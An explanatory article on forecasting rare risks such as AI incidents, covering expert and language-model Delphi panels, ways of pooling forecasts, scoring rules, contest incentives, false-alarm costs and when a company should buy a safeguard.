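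The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imaginary model became more capable. This is partly because a 25 percent chance can rise at most fourfold, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The least certain answers therefore have the most influence on the total. In the simulated results, the average damage was above the middle half of the outcomes, so a minority of very high estimates largely determined it.

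Some answers were also inconsistent. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of their figure for attacks without it, and another gave the same answer however capable the model was. Experts far from the group's average should usually have been less sure of themselves, but this held for only some of them. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

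Breaking an event into steps can push the estimate in either direction. An expert whose estimates are 50 percent too high for all four factors overstates the damage about fivefold. A long chain of steps can make an event look too unlikely, since ten steps that each have an 80 percent chance of success have only an 11 percent chance of all succeeding. The models also cover only the kinds of attack that somebody thought to include. The method reduces misses mainly by making experts consider factors they would otherwise have overlooked and by showing exactly where they disagree. It hasn't yet been shown to make the total more accurate, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

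### Language models as panelists

Nine experts could cover only one of the nine scenarios, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts. For the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower, and the increase in damage they implied was sometimes less than a tenth of the humans'. In some cases its estimates also implied that a more capable AI would do less harm, though the researchers suggest that its assessment of the tasks' difficulty may have been more accurate than theirs. They found that current AI raised the damage in seven of the nine scenarios, but they could compare the model with a human panel in only one.

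Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, went further and had language models play every part in a Delphi study, including the facilitator. They first tested the panels on questions with known answers, asking them to predict an AI agent's score on a hacking test from other agents' results. Over three tests, panels of GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average score. But the true score was inside the panelists' ranges only 39 to 80 percent of the time. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and tests, most of the skill disappeared, so the models were relying heavily on what they knew about the agents.

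Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies of human experts, including the ransomware study. The models again came close to the humans on probabilities and differed more on quantities. Both panels underestimated the ransom payment, and the models' written reasoning showed why. According to the instructions, 30 percent of victims pay, and those who pay hand over $550,000. Four of the five panelists in each group had multiplied these figures to get $165,000 per attack, but the question was only about victims who pay. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6 percent of the human median.

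Agreement with experts is a loose standard for judging a model. In an earlier study of AI-assisted malware, two human panels differed by nearly 17 points on average, so a model could match one panel and be far from the other. In a study of melting ice sheets, the models' median estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human median.

Shared errors are also an extreme problem in panels of models. In the ransomware study, answers from five characters played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points per task before the characters saw one another's answers, and by 0.5 points afterwards. When different models played the same character, their answers still differed by 4.4 points after the discussion. Agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that it is right, and Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at first-round answers and differences between models instead.

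The clearest advantage of using models is speed. A human Delphi study usually takes three or four months, and researchers seldom repeat it when the evidence changes. Lorenz and Fritz reran the ice-sheet study with newer observations, and GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11 to 28 percent. Rerunning a study this way could help when experts are slow to revise their estimates, because a new panel has no earlier answers to defend, but it wouldn't correct mistakes that the models learned from human experts.

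Most of the evidence for these methods comes from studies of reefs, student exercises, political forecasts and AI test scores, where researchers could find out what happened or at least observe people's performance. It doesn't establish that the methods work for AI incidents, where the right answer may depend on how companies test their models or how criminals choose victims. Murray and colleagues argue in their methodology paper that numerical estimates at least make mistakes easier to find. For example, if a model of AI-assisted cybercrime predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses hardly change, its designers will have to explain why.

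## How should rare-event forecasts be scored, combined and acted on?

Suppose four experts estimate the chance that a company will have a serious AI incident next year. Their estimates are 1, 2, 5 and 20 percent. The incident would cost the company $50 million, and a safeguard that would prevent it costs $2 million. If the company followed the IDEA protocol, it would get careful estimates from the experts and take their mean, but another kind of average could reverse its decision on whether to buy the safeguard.

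### When is a safeguard worth buying?

Let *p* be the chance of the incident, *L* the loss it would cause and *C* the cost of the safeguard. Without the safeguard, the company loses *pL* on average. With it, the company pays *C* and loses nothing else. Buying is therefore cheaper when

*pL* > *C*, which means *p* > *C*/*L*.

The cost-to-loss threshold, *C*/*L*, is 2/50 here, or 4 percent. If the safeguard stopped only half of such incidents, the threshold would double to 8 percent.

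All four experts think the incident is unlikely, so a company that asked them only for a yes or no would hear "no" four times, even if the chance was above 4 percent.

### Four experts, one number

The median of the four answers is 3.5 percent and the mean is 7 percent. The answers can also be combined by taking the geometric mean of their odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The four odds are 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526 and 0.25, and the fourth root of their product is 0.0406, which is a probability of 3.9 percent. The company buys the safeguard if it uses the mean, but narrowly decides not to if it uses the median or the geometric mean of odds.

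The averages differ mainly in how they treat the highest and lowest forecasts. If the most worried expert had said 60 percent instead of 20, the mean would rise to 17 percent and the geometric mean of odds to 6 percent. If the least worried had said 0.01 percent instead of 1, the mean would barely change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 1.3 percent. The median would stay at 3.5 percent in both cases.

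The right way to combine expert forecasts depends on why the experts disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out the assumptions behind each method. The mean is correct if each expert's figure is right under a different one of several alternatives, and nobody knows which alternative is true. Multiplying odds is correct if the experts started from the same base rate and each then saw separate evidence.

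A coin example in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows why combining forecasts requires knowing whether they rest on separate evidence. Nobody knows how biased a coin is, and every bias is equally likely. Two experts each see one toss land heads, and each puts the chance of heads next time at two thirds. If they saw the same toss, the combined forecast should also be two thirds. If they saw different tosses, there have been two heads, and the combined forecast should be three quarters, which is higher than any average of their forecasts.

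Forecasters often correct an average forecast by extremizing it, which means moving it further from 50 percent. One way is to raise the average odds to a power above 1. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows mathematically that a small move in this direction is more likely to help than to hurt. For rare events, though, moving away from 50 percent means moving towards zero. If the experts started from a base rate of 1 percent and gave higher forecasts, those forecasts are evidence of danger, and the correction should raise the average. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) includes the starting probability in the calculation for this reason.

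| Method | Combined probability | Buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.5% | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.9% | No |
| Mean | 7% | Yes |
| Extremized away from 50%, power of 1.5 | 0.8% | No |
| Extremized away from a 1% base rate, power of 1.5 | 7.5% | Yes |
| Separate evidence, starting from a 1% base rate | 72% | Yes |

The last figure is 72 percent because the experts' odds are 1, 2, 5 and 25 times the base-rate odds, and the method multiplies these ratios as if each expert had independent evidence. Experts on AI incidents mostly read the same reports, so 72 percent is far too high. It might be reasonable if each of the four had inspected a different part of the company.

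The evidence for these methods comes mostly from events that aren't rare. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) report in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that extremized averages consistently beat simple ones in practice. But much of that practice comes from tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies, where the organisers chose questions about events they thought had between a 10 and a 90 percent chance of happening (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022, *False Dichotomy Alert*). The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is closer to a test on rare events, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median there beat individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. But many of its questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and on those questions whichever method gives the lowest probability looks best.

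Without better evidence, the mean is the most defensible choice for a single decision like the company's. Suppose one engineer gives a dam a 50 percent chance of failing this year and another gives it one in a billion. The geometric mean of the odds is about 1 in 32,000, which would reassure people living below the dam. The mean is 25 percent, and anyone there who can't tell which engineer is right should move out. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean when we trust two experts equally and don't know which to believe. Expected loss is proportional to the probability, so a company that thinks each of its four experts is equally likely to be right should expect to lose 7 percent of $50 million, or $3.5 million.

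Overestimating the risk is also the cheaper mistake here. On average, the company loses $250,000 if it buys when the true chance is 3.5 percent, and $1.5 million if it doesn't buy when the true chance is 7 percent.

### Trusting some experts more

A company could give more weight to the experts who have been right before. Roger Cooke's method, the best-known version, asks experts for ranges on test questions whose answers the researchers know. Experts get more weight if the truth falls inside their ranges about as often as they said it would, and if their ranges are narrow. Those who do badly get no weight. If the expert who said 20 percent failed the test, the mean of the other three would be 2.7 percent, and the company wouldn't buy.

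The method depends on finding test questions that resemble the real one. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Weighting participants by short-run accuracy would therefore have changed the long-term estimates very little. Test questions about AI benchmarks may be just as unhelpful for judging forecasts of criminal misuse.

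### Scoring a forecast of 1 in 1,000

A useful record of rare-event forecasts needs a score that can distinguish a 1 percent forecast from a 0.1 percent forecast. The Brier score barely distinguishes them, and the logarithmic score does much better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. It is also a proper scoring rule, and scores closer to zero are better.

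| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Logarithmic score if it happens | Logarithmic score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | −4.6 | −0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | −6.9 | −0.001 |

If a type of event happens 1 percent of the time, a forecaster who always says 0.1 percent will have an average Brier score less than 1 percent worse than one who always says 1 percent, but an average logarithmic score 25 percent worse.

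The difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores also shows how much likelier the actual outcomes were under one set of forecasts than under the other. When AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3 percent scored −3.8 and the experts' 8.6 percent scored −2.5. The result was 3.7 times as likely under the experts' forecast, which is modest evidence in their favour. It would take about 210 independent questions, with about two events among them, for the outcomes to be 20 times as likely under the 1 percent forecast as under the 0.1 percent one.

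The drawback of the logarithmic score is that one surprise can decide a forecaster's whole record. Someone who assigns zero probability to an event that happens receives a score of minus infinity. Tetlock and colleagues suggest using the logarithmic score when decision-makers worry most about missing unlikely events.

### Emphasising the tail without rewarding alarm

Threshold-weighted scores avoid the forecaster's dilemma, in which grading only disasters rewards constant alarm, by counting every case while concentrating on the dangerous part of the range. They require a forecast of the whole range of outcomes. For growth, the economist states a chance *F*(*z*) that growth will be at or below each possible figure *z*. If growth turns out to be *y*, the score is

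∫ *w*(*z*) (*F*(*z*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*,

where **1**{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if growth was at or below *z* and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier scores for every threshold *z*, with weights *w*(*z*). To concentrate on recessions, we set the weight to 1 below zero growth and to 0 above it. An economist who predicts a recession every year then gets a bad score in every year of growth.

Lerch and colleagues applied both approaches to their three simulated forecasters. Lower scores are better.

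| Forecaster | Score on the highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted score on all outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Uninformed | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The threshold-weighted score identifies the extremist as a poor forecaster, and in the US growth data it mostly restored the ranking that the ordinary scores had given. But it barely distinguishes the perfect forecaster from the uninformed one. It also has a weakness that matters for AI: if no extreme event happens during the test, the forecaster who gave one the lowest probability gets the best score, even if that probability was too low.

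Weather forecasters, who have far more data, already use these scores. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses them to compare an AI model with a conventional one, and cites a study in which meteorologists predicted extreme temperatures better than automated systems did, as measured by a related score. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) extends the idea to single-number predictions, so economists could apply it to ordinary growth forecasts.

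However, no proper score fully checks the tail. *Assessing the Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Hannaoui, 2026) describes a proof that a forecast can be badly wrong about extremes and still get almost the same expected score as the true distribution. A simple extra check is to divide the number of extreme events that happened by the sum of the probabilities given to all the possible ones. If a panel's probabilities for 200 possible incidents add up to four and eight happen, the ratio is 2, and the panel rated incidents half as likely as it should have. A full check also tests whether the events were as severe as forecast. Hannaoui reports that for the top 5 percent of outcomes this takes about 100,000 observations, which AI researchers won't have for serious incidents.

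### Prizes that reward dishonest forecasts

Most forecasting contests give a prize only to whoever has the best score, so forecasters can sometimes improve their chances of winning by misreporting their beliefs, even under a proper scoring rule.

Suppose two people compete to forecast most accurately whether an AI incident will happen. One thinks the chance is 5 percent and knows that her rival will say 3. If she reports 5, she wins only if the incident happens, but if she reports 2, she wins whenever it doesn't, which she expects 95 percent of the time. In a large contest, she can instead gain by overstating the chance. If 50 rivals have already said zero, joining them gives her less than a 2 percent chance of the prize. If she alone says 50 percent, she wins whenever the incident happens, which gives her a 5 percent chance.

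Some real contestants think this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, who modelled the other entries as well as the games and chose the forecasts most likely to win a prize.

They also prove that if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner, no contest can always make honesty the best strategy. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores give better odds. With two forecasters, each starts with a 50 percent chance of the prize and gains half the amount by which her Brier score beats her rival's. In the example, honesty gives a 50.02 percent chance of winning, and reporting 2 percent gives 49.98 percent. Honesty is now the best strategy, but its advantage is tiny for rare events.

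Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, say that no meaningful contest has ever used such a lottery, partly because organisers dislike adding chance to the result. They propose grading each forecaster against the best combination of the other forecasters' answers, worked out after the outcomes are known. Someone who gave 6 percent to an event that happened would no longer score badly if the best combination had given it 4 percent. This reduces the role of luck, and in tests on real forecasts the scores predicted later accuracy better than those from the usual method. But they haven't proved that honesty is the best strategy under this method, and it could give good marks to a panel that agreed on the wrong answer, hiding the shared miss.

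The simplest design pays every expert according to their own score. Organisers prefer one large prize because it attracts attention and is cheaper to administer, but neither reason matters much for a panel of ten specialists.

Even without prizes, a scoring formula can distort forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows this for Good Judgment Open, which multiplied a forecaster's score by the share of a question's life in which they took part. Suppose a question can run for 100 days and an incident will happen on day 10 or not at all. If it happens, the question closes and an early forecast gets its full weight, but otherwise the same forecast gets only a tenth. A forecaster who believes the chance is 5 percent does best by reporting 34 percent. Early forecasts of incidents on such a platform may therefore be too high.

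### Questions that nobody can score for decades

We can't use outcomes to grade a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose grading forecasters against one another. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into two teams that can't communicate, and ask everyone to predict the other team's median answer. Closer predictions win larger prizes. If the other team is careful, the best way to guess its answer is to work out the right answer.

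The method fails if all the forecasters expect each other to be lazy, since they could all win by answering zero. Karger and colleagues argue that this can't last if the forecasters know that at least one person will always do the work. A forecaster may also ignore evidence that the other team probably hasn't seen, but if 50 people on that team each have an independent 10 percent chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 percent. Shared bias is harder to deal with, because a forecaster who thinks the other team is complacent about AI should predict a complacent answer. Karger and colleagues expect good forecasters to be unbiased, but short-run records may not show who is good at forecasting long-term risks.

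In their main experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten short-term outcomes such as oil prices and the weather. Some could win money for forecasts close to the outcome, some for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and others only by chance. The first two groups did about equally well, and both did better than the third. On a measure using the full range of each answer, people graded against the panel did slightly worse than those graded against outcomes.

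That test was weaker than it seems. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants were predicting superforecasters' forecasts rather than each other's, which is closer to an older method. None of the questions concerned an event decades away. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless recommend reciprocal scoring for such risks, and argue that better forecasts for even the next one to five years could save a great many lives.

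### How many false alarms are worth it?

At a given level of skill, forecasters can catch more disasters only by raising more false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical curves based on tournament results. To catch half the events, superforecasters would raise an alarm in 16 percent of cases where nothing happens, and ordinary forecasters in 31 percent.

We can add the company's costs to their figures. Suppose 1,000 companies face the same decision, 50 of them will have an incident, and every company that receives an alarm buys the safeguard. The total cost would be $2.5 billion if nobody bought it and $2 billion if everybody did.

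| Incidents caught | False alarm rate, superforecasters | Total cost | False alarm rate, ordinary forecasters | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | $1.60 billion | 31% | $1.89 billion |
| 84% | 50% | $1.43 billion | 67% | $1.76 billion |
| 99% | 90% | $1.83 billion | 96% | $1.95 billion |

The policy with the lowest expected loss catches 84 percent of the incidents, even though 92 percent of the superforecasters' alarms would be false. These figures are rough because the curves describe events with base rates of 10 to 90 percent, and the incident here has a base rate of 5 percent.

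The calculation also assumes that companies keep acting on warnings. If so many false alarms led them to ignore half of the warnings at random, the total cost would rise from $1.43 billion to $1.97 billion, hardly better than buying the safeguard for everyone. If forecasters caught only half the incidents but companies acted on every warning, the cost would be lower, at $1.60 billion. The best number of alarms therefore depends on how quickly companies stop responding.

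Some warnings fail because they are vague. Philip Tetlock said at a conference reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026) that phrases such as "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20 to 80 percent, and that prominent experts have little reason to give numbers because they risk losing status if they are wrong. That vagueness would matter for a safeguard costing $25 million, where the threshold is 50 percent, but not for the company in our example, since even 20 percent is well above its threshold. Rounding also makes forecasts less accurate. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the accuracy gained from precise numbers was especially large for very rare events, such as mass atrocities.

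Other warnings are clear enough, but nobody has decided in advance how to respond to them. Tetlock and colleagues note that microbiology textbooks had warned of a pandemic like COVID-19 for 20 years, and that ignoring the signs that intensified in late 2019 did great harm. They argue that forecasters should estimate the probability of an event and policymakers should choose the threshold for action, because that choice is a value judgement. If policymakers set the threshold before a warning arrives, they can't quietly raise it when acting becomes inconvenient.

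### Should preparation wait for a forecast?

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, thinks much of this effort is misdirected. According to Tetlock and colleagues' reply, Taleb and his co-authors called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" because tournaments can't estimate the risk of the largest disasters. Some processes, such as epidemics, multiply, so one event can do more harm than all the others combined. Forecasting ordinary events slightly better then helps little if forecasters miss a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Taleb's group would take precautions against such systemic risks even if that meant many false alarms.

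Tetlock and colleagues reply that the programme was designed to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that would soon be settled, not to estimate such risks. They concede that the gains from training and selecting forecasters probably shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested how well superforecasters handle extreme risks. But they argue that Taleb's position also depends on probabilities, because his group accepts that some claims of risk are frivolous, and telling those from serious ones requires at least a rough idea of how likely each is. Otherwise anyone with a frightening story about genetically modified crops or a particle collider could block them. Governments also cannot afford to prepare for everything, so they have to set priorities.

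Under the cost-to-loss rule, a safeguard that costs $250,000 and prevents a $50 million loss is worth buying if the chance of that loss is above 0.5 percent, so the company should buy it whichever of its four experts is right. It shouldn't buy a $15 million safeguard against the same loss, because the threshold would be 30 percent. A better forecast could change its decision only for safeguards costing between $500,000 and $10 million. As the possible loss grows, more precautions become worth taking on any plausible estimate, and Taleb's group is right that delaying those to wait for a better forecast would be a mistake. Their argument is weaker for expensive precautions, and for choosing among many risks when there isn't enough money to address them all.

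Preparation can also limit the damage from events that nobody prevented. At the Harvard Kennedy School conference, Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, said officials should assume disasters will happen and measure success by the harm they avoid, such as 4,000 deaths instead of 100,000. Hospitals and backup systems that are useful in several kinds of emergency are easier to justify, because the chances of those emergencies add up.

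Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done differently in late 2019 if briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1 to 10 percent. By the cost-to-loss rule, the president should have added precautions costing between 1 and 10 percent of the losses they would prevent, since those costing less were already worthwhile at the 1 percent estimate. They also ask whether a president would have been more likely to act if the briefers had presented a record of their past accuracy.
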